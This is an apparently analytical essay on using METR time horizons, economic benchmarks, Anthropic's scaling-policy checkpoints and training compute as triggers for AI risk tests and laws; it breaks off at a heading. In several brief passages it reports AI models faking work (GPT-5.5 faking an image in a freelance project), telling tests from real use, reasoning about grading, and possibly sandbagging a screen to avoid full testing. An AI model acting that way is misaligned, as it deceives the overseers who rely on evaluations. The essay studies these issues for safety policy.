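Companies pay for AI agents that can finish long software projects, and a rising time horizon shows that agents are getting better at this. Critics of using the time horizon to measure risk say that it conflates usefulness with danger. The danger a useful model adds also depends on factors that a time horizon doesn't measure: what the model can access, which safeguards are on, what its users want, and how much it helps the people they might attack.

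### Why METR tests software work

METR chose its tasks partly to measure danger and partly for convenience. In the September 2025 AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, gave three reasons for focusing on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The threat models that most concern METR depend on these fields, so Rein considers ability in them "highly relevant for estimating risk, in particular, catastrophic risk from AI systems". AI developers also concentrate on this kind of work. Finally, "it's just easier to measure AI capabilities in these domains", because a program can check whether code works but not whether a story is good.

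METR picked work that matters for its own threat models, and companies happen to sell the same work, so METR didn't mistake a commercial measure for a safety measure. People make that mistake when they apply time horizons to other dangers, such as biological weapons.

The horizon isn't a very good measure of usefulness either. METR (2026) warns in its note on the horizon's limitations that people can't hand a model every task shorter than its 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double automation, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular work from the research institute Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and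 GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that their successors also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

Criminals can often accept less reliability than a business can. A firm would not want a payroll agent that paid only half the staff correctly, but a gang with many targets can tolerate frequent failures. For this kind of misuse, the 50% horizon may be a better guide to harm than to commercial value.

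### False alarms and missed dangers

A bank might buy an agent with a 40-hour horizon to rewrite its old payroll programs in a modern programming language. The agent would work on a copy of the bank's systems with no internet connection, and an engineer would approve every change. An eight-hour threshold would flag this agent even though it would add very little risk. The same model would add more risk if it had an open network connection and no safeguards, but its horizon would be the same.

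A small company could train a model on virus genomes to predict which mutations would let a virus escape immunity. The model couldn't use a command line or write a program, so METR's method would give it no time horizon, but it could greatly help someone make a weapon. A general model that only gives advice can also fall below a time-horizon threshold, as Claude Opus 4 would have if the threshold were eight hours.

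These models pass because METR designed the horizon to leave out expertise. Rein told AXRP that METR wanted to explain why models could solve olympiad problems that defeat nearly everyone, yet often failed at tasks slightly harder than booking a flight. METR therefore tries to "factor out" the expertise a task requires and get closer to measuring the number of actions it takes. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Both take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can do the second. A biosecurity analyst wants to know about this kind of rare knowledge, which the horizon leaves out.

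An agent's time horizon also doesn't measure how much defenders gain from the agent, so the balance between attack and defence can change a great deal while the horizon stays the same. Suppose a supplier of hospital software and a criminal gang have the same agent. If the supplier runs it before each release and fixes the flaws it finds, the gang's copy will find far fewer, because copies of a model tend to find the same flaws. But if hospitals take six months to install the fixes, the gang can study each fix to learn what was wrong and attack the hospitals that are still waiting.

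### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case for looking at deployment instead of capability. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people's power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence. A model that could in principle run a company has no power over one until somebody gives it accounts, money and authority. Kapoor also told the Carnegie Endowment in an interview that even a capable system gains real-world power only through the choices of people and institutions.

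If this is right, the most useful controls apply where AI systems are used. Narayanan and Kapoor favour auditing, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege" (giving a system only the access its job requires). They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, because such policies concentrate power and create single points of failure. A horizon threshold that restricted access to the strongest models would be such a policy.

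The argument works well for the bank's payroll agent. It is weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the user decides how much access to give it and can remove the safeguards. For such models, capability is a much larger part of the risk.

The people who design thresholds for AI companies partly agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability an "indirect proxy for risk" and admits that capability thresholds may miss how people use a system after its release. In theory, a risk threshold would solve this by limiting the probability and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do when they limit catastrophic failures per flight hour. But AI lacks aviation's long records of well-understood failures, so the Forum prefers capability thresholds for now. It also sees promise in outcome-based thresholds, where the developer names an intolerable outcome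 and tests whether its model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it. A time horizon can't serve as such a threshold on its own because it isn't tied to any outcome.

### When competence is the danger

The objection that time horizon conflates usefulness with danger is weakest for loss of control. METR's greatest concern at the time of the AXRP interview was AI research automation, which could give one organisation enormous power. That organisation's methods for checking its models might also stop working without anyone noticing, for instance because a model understood exactly how the organisation was testing it. Skill at long software and research projects would make this possible, and customers pay for that same skill.

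The distinction between capability and power is less reassuring here, because the developer supplies the power. A company that wants faster research will give its agents its code, its computers and permission to run experiments, and may do so long before it releases the model. Auditing and least privilege also work inside a company, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, but somebody has to show that they work well enough. In October, METR's reviewers gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards than to the limits of its models.

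Usefulness and danger overlap closely in this field. When METR studied Anthropic's research, for example, Anthropic redacted facts from the study that would have helped outsiders judge the danger and were also valuable to competitors.

A software horizon does not measure research judgement, but models are improving at that too. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

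### How economic benchmarks rank the same models

If the horizon mainly measures usefulness, it should rank models in much the same order as tests of paid work do. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed one such test, the Remote Labor Index. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes its 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, which include animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

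Several models, including the four in the table, have both an automation rate and a horizon on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The horizons in the table predate METR's March 2026 correction. The ones for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are from *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter that tracks METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 3.8% |
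| GPT-5.2 | 6.6 hours | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 4.2% |

The two rankings of these four models are nearly the same. Only GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 change places, and they are about three projects apart on the index. Four models are too few to prove much, especially since the two tests used different scaffolds, but the result fits the idea that both measures follow general progress.

That progress has been fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, up from a best of 2.5% at the index's launch. The Center also tried to calculate time horizons from the results but could not, because success did not fall as projects took people longer, much as Mertens and colleagues found for ordinary work tasks. Current models finish in minutes some digital art that would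 take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

The ranking of the newest models depends on the kind of work. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of commercially valuable work but calls it bad at software engineering. In banking, law and consulting, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* give Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5% and Fable 5.1 a score of 68.6%, although the margins of error overlap. OpenAI has its own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, but gave no result on it for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

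These differences matter for safety because OpenAI rates both Astra models as Critical for cyber. A rule based on software engineering would have flagged Fable 5.1 before GPT-6 Astra, so a software ranking can put a model with Critical hacking ability second. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is less dangerous, which would require the same hacking tests on both models.

An economic benchmark would be a strange threshold for most catastrophic risks. One project in the Remote Labor Index is to redesign an engagement ring, which doesn't measure an AI's ability to work with pathogens. Its makers use the index mainly to track automation. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* puts it at the centre of the organisation's work on job losses. A threshold on the automation rate would make more sense for that work.

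Rogue replication is a partial exception, because an AI system running independently would have to pay for its computers. The average project in the index is worth $632.60. If Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects regardless of their price, it earns about $100 per attempt. The test allowed it to spend up to $150 per project, and it would lose money if it always spent that much. It might still make a profit, because many projects cost less than the limit to attempt and an agent could pick the jobs it does best. It could also get money by stealing. Even so, for this one step in one threat model, a freelance benchmark is more informative than a time horizon measured on software tasks.

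### What a threshold would do to the measurements

Developers currently want high scores. Rein told AXRP that the horizon trend seems closer to an economic model than to an ordinary benchmark, because it comes from firms competing to train better models. OpenAI's economic researchers link benchmark gains to faster growth in use by companies, according to Newsroom America.

A threshold would give developers a reason to report a low horizon while still building models with a long one. They could easily do this without lying, by choosing how the model is tested. In the Lyptus study, a larger token budget raised GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon from well below eight hours to well above, so the choice of budget would decide whether the model crossed an eight-hour threshold. The setup can matter just as much. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of abstract puzzles with the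 organiser's standard setup and 99.9% with a different one. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score, but a company facing a threshold would have reason to submit the lower one.

Such a law would also make the trend harder to interpret. Developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, which inflates current scores, but under a threshold they would try to keep scores low. If growth slowed after the law took effect, a regulator could not easily tell whether models were improving more slowly or developers had stopped trying to score well.

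A good threshold should also reward a developer for making its model safer. Biological thresholds can do this. Amazon, for example, brought its model back below them with more training and better content filters, which hardly affect ordinary customers. But a developer can't shorten its model's time horizon on software tasks without damaging the capability customers pay for. If the rule applied only to released models, the developer could also keep its best agents for internal research, where they are most dangerous according to METR's main threat model.

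Developers can understate results only so far, since customers and competitors would notice if a supposedly weak model did a week's work. A regulator could hold developers to the best result they publish anywhere, including in advertisements, though some would then publish less. A better protection is to let an outside tester choose the scaffold and the budget. The tester should also be free to reveal that a developer has withheld something important, as METR was in its study of Anthropic.

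### Suites made of harmful work

The most obvious fix is to build the suite only from tasks that lead towards a particular harm. AISI already does this for hacking, and Kinniment and colleagues chose evaluations relevant to speeding up AI research for METR's November update. A horizon measured on such a suite is much more clearly connected to risk. But the regulator would no longer have a single number, because a separate horizon for each harm amounts to a set of domain-specific thresholds measured in hours.

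Measuring time horizons only on hacking tasks would not fully separate danger from usefulness either. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 fields in which they expect AI to earn the most money. These include cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, which are also areas of concern in safety frameworks. A hacking suite would no longer flag an agent that is good only at payroll programs, but it would still flag one that a security company uses to find and fix flaws.

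One could return to a single number by taking a model's longest horizon on any of the harmful task suites. This would identify a specialised hacking agent that an average would hide. It would still miss models that do harm by advising people, and it assumes that a ten-hour horizon in hacking is as worrying as a ten-hour horizon in AI research, which nobody has shown.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives a more general reason to distrust such comparisons. A test score is at best loosely related to the ability people care about, so it can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Lewis points out that if hours were proportional to ability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which raised the horizon from about five hours to 12, would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. A score can even rank models in the wrong order of danger, because a weaker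 model without safeguards may do more harm than a stronger one with them.

More realistic tasks would reduce the bias towards work that is easy to score, but they need human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and calibrated it on older models. It ranked the models almost correctly, but it put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. An automated judge is good enough for following progress. A legal threshold depends on the exact level, so people would have to do the judging, and much of the cost advantage over domain tests would disappear.

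A regulator could instead keep the software horizon and add conditions about deployment. Stronger safeguards might apply only when an agent with a long horizon can act outside a closed system without approval, or when anyone can download it. The bank's payroll agent would then be exempt. The regulator would have to count a developer's internal use as deployment and recheck systems over time, because a customer can connect a closed system to the internet in an afternoon. These conditions would remove many false alarms, but the rule would still miss the virus model, so the developer would need a separate biology test.

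## A horizon as the trigger for domain-specific tests

A developer that needs separate biology and cyber tests could still use the time horizon to decide which models to run them on. Every new model would get the cheap general measurement, and only models above a set threshold would get the expensive tests for each kind of harm.

Large developers already test in stages, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes. They first compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they have already judged safe, which takes days. If the results are inconclusive, they test for specific skills whose lack, experts think, holds attackers back. This can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Last, they simulate the threat, for example by having novices attempt harmless versions of the steps towards a weapon, with and without the model. These simulations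 take so many resources that the Frontier Model Forum doubts developers can run them for every model.

Measuring a time horizon is slow for a first stage. METR needs at least one to two weeks, about as long as the second stage takes, so measuring the horizon first saves work mainly when it lets a developer skip the trials with people. A developer could shorten the measurement, because it only needs to know whether the model is above the threshold. It could run only the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that are eight hours or longer. Six runs of each would be 186 runs instead of more than a thousand. The result would be less precise, so the threshold would have to be lower.

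### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that smaller developers can adapt. Under it, a developer may treat its models as safe from catastrophic risk if three conditions hold:

- The models score below a general capability threshold on ordinary benchmarks.
- They score below "pre-hazard" thresholds on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
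- The developer has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

If any condition fails, the developer has to run intensive tests for dangerous capabilities and adopt matching safeguards.

METR left the thresholds blank. It advises developers to set the general thresholds conservatively below the performance of the best models of early 2024, and gives reference scores to help them choose.

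| Threshold | Benchmark | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| General | MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | GPT-4o 85.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, o1 91.8% |
| General | MATH (mathematics problems) | Grok 2 76.1%, GPT-4o 76.6% |
| General | HumanEval (short programs) | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Weapons | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | GPT-4o 57.4%, o1-preview 73.1%, human experts 79% |
| Weapons | BioLP-bench (laboratory procedures) | GPT-4o 20%, o1 33%, average expert 38.4% |
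| Hacking | eyeballvul (finding flaws in code) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1%, Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

Suppose a developer sets its ProtocolQA threshold at 50%. A model that scores 55% then needs the full tests, even if it is poor at mathematics and programming. Developers can therefore use the general measure to decide that a model needs the full tests, but they can't skip those tests on the basis of that measure alone.

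None of these benchmarks produces a time horizon, but a developer could add one to the general thresholds. That would improve the thresholds in one respect, because the listed general benchmarks consist of short questions and exercises, which reveal little about long autonomous work. The developer would still need the biology tests and the rule about training data to catch models that are dangerous without being good agents.

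METR also asks developers to forecast how much training computation would push a model past each threshold, and to discuss the forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months. A developer can then prepare the expensive tests before it needs them.

### Anthropic's 2–8 hour checkpoint

For more than two years, Anthropic used a threshold measured in hours of expert work, but only for autonomy risk. It always tested for biological weapons risk separately.

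This trigger began as a capability threshold in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The company wanted a warning sign that a model might be able to gather resources and keep itself running without human help. It planned to test models on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as adding a hidden behaviour to a small language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that passed half of the tasks needed the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, which included security that would probably stop criminals from stealing it.

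The ten tries made this line much lower than it looks. If tries are independent, a model with only a 6.7% chance per try has an even chance of passing a task at least once in ten. With the simple odds used earlier, that success rate on a four-hour task corresponds to a 50% horizon of 17 minutes. If a model always gets the same result on the same task, the line is at four hours. The true value is in between, because repeated attempts at a task tend to give the same result. Anthropic counted one success in ten because it expected developers could easily make such a model much more reliable.

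Anthropic listed only five tasks, as placeholders, and later used a suite of five as an early-warning test. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the policy, pointed out that five tasks are too few if they are as hard as the threshold. A model that can do exactly half of all such tasks has a 50% chance of passing two or fewer of the five, and a model that can do 60% of them would still pass two or fewer about a third of the time. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance, objected that the threshold is hard to relate to a level of risk for society.

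In October 2024, Anthropic (2024) turned the threshold into a checkpoint, the ability to do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" autonomously. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it no longer thought this ability required ASL-3. The new policy instead had a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic considered failure to reach the checkpoint sufficient evidence that a model had not crossed the research threshold.

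If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test for the full threshold and publish an update on its progress. It also aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by then. In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold into two, one for replacing an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic speed-up. It kept the checkpoint as a way to rule out both.

This reasoning is sound for a screening test. A model that can't do a day's software engineering can hardly do the whole job of a researcher, which includes that and more. But passing the test doesn't show that a model can do research, because many models that can do a day's engineering still can't.

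### What happened when models reached the checkpoint

In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for the checkpoint in two ways. One test used 42 real programming problems that people had estimated would take more than an hour, with a pass mark of 50%. The other was a single public task from METR, writing an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, with a pass mark of 20%.

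Sonnet 4 got the same mixed result as Opus 4. It was below the threshold on the first test, solving 15.4 problems on average, and above it on the second, succeeding in 8 of 29 attempts. METR's horizon for Opus 4, about 80 minutes, fits the first test better. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, that horizon implies a success rate of 40% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks.

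Anthropic set the duplicate-line task aside as too easy and relied on harder tests it had designed for the research threshold itself. In one, Opus 4 made a piece of machine-learning code run about 73 times faster, still below the mark for the hardest version of the task. Anthropic also asked four of its researchers whether Opus 4 could completely automate the work of a junior colleague, and all four said no. By the time of its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic had dropped the duplicate-line task from its list of tests but kept the programming problems.

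The screen served its main purpose, because a result above the threshold led to harder tests. But it did not test whether the checkpoint would make Anthropic improve its security on time, because the company introduced ASL-3 protections with Opus 4 anyway, out of concern about biological weapons.

It is hard to say when a model reached the checkpoint, because Anthropic's wording, "reliably complete a majority" of such tasks, could mean a success rate of either 50% or 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours in late 2025, which is in the middle of the range. But Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February 2026, which is below the range. A regulator that copied the checkpoint would have to state the success rate as well as the hours.

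### Whether the checkpoint should have had requirements of its own

Some critics wanted Anthropic to require ASL-3 protections at the checkpoint itself. After Opus 4, the next autonomy threshold was a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. Reaching it would have required security that Anthropic already had and a written argument that the model was not pursuing goals of its own in dangerous ways. Nothing between the checkpoint and this threshold would have forced the company to add protections, and a model that crosses the threshold amounts to an unlimited supply of researchers. Requirements at the checkpoint would have given Anthropic practice while mistakes would still have done little harm. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also judged that the new research threshold was much higher than the old autonomy threshold.

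Anthropic answered that models at this level weren't dangerous enough, and events so far support that. Several models passed through the two-to-eight-hour range, and METR still judged the autonomy risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low. The critics had a better point about preparation. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had few hard tests left and relied mainly on its staff survey. It would have been useful to require that the tests for the next threshold be ready, and hard enough to last, before a model could pass the checkpoint.

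### What replaced it

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the entry-level researcher threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped both that threshold and the checkpoint.

Anthropic replaced them with a threshold based on how much AI speeds up AI progress, which does not depend on the length of any task. It also added a sabotage threshold for AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and deception. The sabotage threshold depends partly on how people use a model, which a horizon can't measure.

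Version 3.0 has no screen of the earlier kind. Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months covering all its public models, as well as internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It added that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research might be sensible, with less demanding safeguards. The checkpoint could have become such a threshold. In April, Anthropic clarified that the acceleration threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, but its summaries of the revisions up to May 2026 mention no new checkpoint. For newer models, Anthropic states which threat models apply, such as "Autonomy threat model 1" for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

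### Where to put the line

Missing a dangerous model costs far more than running a needless test, so the time horizon that triggers the tests should be low. The Frontier Model Forum gives the same reason for developers to include too many models rather than too few. As a rule, a developer should run the full tests whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds the cost of the tests divided by the cost of a miss. For example, suppose the tests cost $2 million and a miss costs $1 billion. The tests are then worth running if the chance is above 0.2%.

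The line also has to leave enough time to test models and build safeguards before the danger arrives. If *D* is the horizon at which models become dangerous, *d* is the doubling time in months and *L* is the number of months of warning needed, the line should be at

*D* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

Suppose the dangerous level is a horizon of 40 hours, though nobody has established this. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 1.67 times in six months, growing by a factor of about 3.17. To give six months of warning, the trigger for domain-specific tests should therefore be a horizon of 40/3.17, or about 12.6 hours.

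| Warning needed | Line if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Line if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22.4 hours | 29.7 hours |
| 6 months | 12.6 hours | 22.1 hours |
| 9 months | 7.1 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 12 months | 4.0 hours | 12.2 hours |

The events of 2026 suggest that a threshold of 12.6 hours would have been too high. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours in February, would not have triggered the full tests. The first model above the threshold was probably Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May. By August 7, OpenAI was already restricting its own work on Astra, a model that can do tasks of about a working week. The threshold would therefore have given about three months' warning, instead of the six months there would have been if Opus 4.6 had triggered the tests.

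Horizons grow in jumps, when a developer finishes a new model. If a developer finishes one every three months, a model can be just below the line and its successor well above it, which loses up to three months of warning. To be sure of six months of warning, the developer should use the line for nine months, which is 7.1 hours. If the measured horizon could also be half the true one, the line should drop to about 3.5 hours, roughly the horizon of GPT-5 in August 2025. The developer also has to measure its models before release, or it loses the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

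### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers produce 200 new models in a year and ten are dangerous, seven because they can carry out long projects alone and three because they give good advice about weapons.

| Rule for running the full tests | Models tested | Dangerous models found | Needless tests | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon above 40 hours | 12 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
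| Horizon above 12.6 hours | 30 | 7 | 23 | 3 |
| Horizon above 4 hours | 70 | 8 | 62 | 2 |
| Horizon above 4 hours, or a high score on a cheap biology test | 85 | 10 | 75 | 0 |
| Test every model | 200 | 10 | 190 | 0 |

With a threshold of 40 hours, the screen misses the three advisers and three autonomous models whose horizons were underestimated. Lowering the threshold to 12.6 hours catches the three autonomous models. Lowering it again to four hours requires 40 more tests and catches only one more dangerous model, an adviser that is also a fairly good agent. That is worth doing if missing a dangerous model is worse than running 40 more tests.

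Testing every model takes 130 more tests than using the four-hour line and finds the last two dangerous models. By the same reasoning, it is the better choice if missing one dangerous model is worse than running 65 extra tests, which is surely true for a catastrophic harm. A horizon alone is therefore a poor screen, even when its line is low. The cheap biology test changes the result because it finds the same two models with only 15 extra tests. A real test would not be perfect, but this is why METR's template combines general and hazard-specific measures.

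### Where a screen fails

No time-horizon threshold is low enough to catch harms that need almost no autonomous work, such as weapons advice given in short answers. Small models can usually skip domain-specific tests, but the Frontier Model Forum makes an exception for those trained mainly on biological sequences. It also recommends a closer look at models with a new kind of ability that could help with laboratory work, even if their general scores are low.

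Weak elicitation is a bigger problem for a screen than for the tests that follow, because a screen is supposed to be quick. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, but it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputed this. An Anthropic employee replied that under-elicitation had been significant but didn't matter because the models were so far from the thresholds, a defence that works only for models far below them.

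A test can mislead if it is poorly fitted to the model. On one set of research tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic was still looking for the cause, but suspected that it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly to the older model. If these tasks had been used to decide which models needed the full tests, Opus 4 might have skipped them even though it was the stronger model, while Sonnet 3.7 had to take them.

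A model could also do badly on purpose. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal states appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. In both cases the company found only modest effects on behaviour. If a model did hide its ability, two-stage testing would make the problem worse, because the model could avoid the full tests just by doing badly on the first one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests investigating unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones. A developer could therefore run the full tests on any model whose horizon is far below what would be expected from its size and training.

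Models can also improve after the test. Users find better prompts and tools, often within months of a release, and may combine two models with different strengths. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic repeated its full assessment after six months of such improvements. It used calendar time because it couldn't measure their effect precisely, though it informally estimated that they were equivalent to tripling training computation each year. A horizon below the trigger threshold should also expire after a set time. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, six months is a long time to rely on one measurement, and a developer that adds a better scaffold should measure again immediately.

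The last problem is that the best models are now all above any sensible line. Their horizons are about 40 hours, more than three times the 12.6-hour line and ten times the four-hour one. For these models, the screen only delays the full tests by a week or two. A relative trigger can still help to decide which updates need new tests. In 2025, for example, Anthropic required a full assessment of any model that had improved on tests in risky fields at least as much as it would from a fourfold increase in effective computation (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). The trigger suggested earlier, a doubling of the horizon, would work similarly, as long as the suite has enough hard tasks.

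### Who can still skip the full tests

A screen saves the most work for developers well behind the frontier. If the best models have a 40-hour horizon, a developer one year behind has a horizon of about four hours and will cross the 12.6-hour line in six months, which gives it time to hire specialists and prepare its tests. It shouldn't expect a regulator to raise the line as the frontier advances, because a 40-hour model doesn't become less capable of harm when other models reach 400 hours.

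The exemption is harder to justify for a developer that lets anyone download its models. AISI found that the best downloadable model was between four and seven months behind closed ones at hacking. On the software trend, that gap would put its horizon between about 10 and 19 hours, a range that includes the 12.6-hour line. The developer can't recall such a model or improve its safeguards later, and users can wait for better tools. A lower line, such as four hours, would make sense for these models.

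Large developers can save work on their smaller models and minor updates. The many companies that adapt an existing model for one purpose can also save work. A firm that trains a small model to sort insurance claims could run the long tasks and a cheap biology test in a few days. If the model fails nearly all the long tasks and does poorly on the biology test, the firm has no good reason to pay for a trial with novices in a laboratory.

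## Time horizon and training compute as legal triggers

A legal trigger is a fact that puts a model or its developer under a legal duty, such as publishing a safety framework or paying for an audit. A company that sets its own screening threshold can change it, repeat a test with a doubtful result, or run the full tests anyway. A legislature, however, has to write rules for companies that may not want to comply, and a court may have to decide whether a rule applied.

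Developers need to know in advance whether they will meet the trigger, because it's too late to secure a model after a thief has copied it. Checking should be cheap, since most companies that check will find that the law doesn't cover them. The answer should also be hard to dispute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US Congress, has penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would give a company a strong reason to contest the statistics. Developers shouldn't be able to avoid the trigger without making their models less dangerous. The trigger also has to be related to risk, or the law will burden the wrong companies.

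The main laws so far use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Training compute meets the first three requirements well and the last two less well. A time horizon is more closely related to some risks, but it is worse on almost everything else.

### The lines in force

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Such a model is classified as having "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may add models below the threshold to the class.

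California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold ten times as high. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about serious incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework.

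New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely copies the three states' definitions. The main change is that the draft exempts companies with revenue of $50 million or less altogether, whereas the states use revenue only to decide which companies have heavier duties.

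| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute line | Revenue condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025 | 10²⁵ | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | 10²⁶ | Same as California |

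CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high American compute thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order also set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This would have covered a small model that predicts virus mutations, which a time-horizon threshold or a general compute threshold would miss. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California kept only the general compute threshold.

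### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the standard case for using compute as a legal trigger. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and developers can measure it cheaply, know it before training and have outsiders verify it. Using less usually makes a model less capable, so developers also have a reason not to cut compute just to stay below a threshold.

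For a language model, the usual approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 · *N* · *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) that the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The six consists of about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the model afterwards. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It is above the European line and below the Californian one.

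An auditor can check that figure against the hardware. If the developer rents 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second and keeps them 40% busy, the chips do 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, and the training should take about 87 days. If the invoices show 300 days, the developer needs to explain the discrepancy. The Commission accepts both methods in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

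The developer in this example knows before training starts that the European duties will apply. It can't measure the model's time horizon until training has produced a usable model, and staff may start using that model for research before the test is finished. A developer can forecast the horizon earlier, but a forecast would be a poor basis for fining the developer.

Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, as the Frontier Model Forum also concluded. They don't think compute should decide which safeguards a model needs.

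### Where compute and ability come apart

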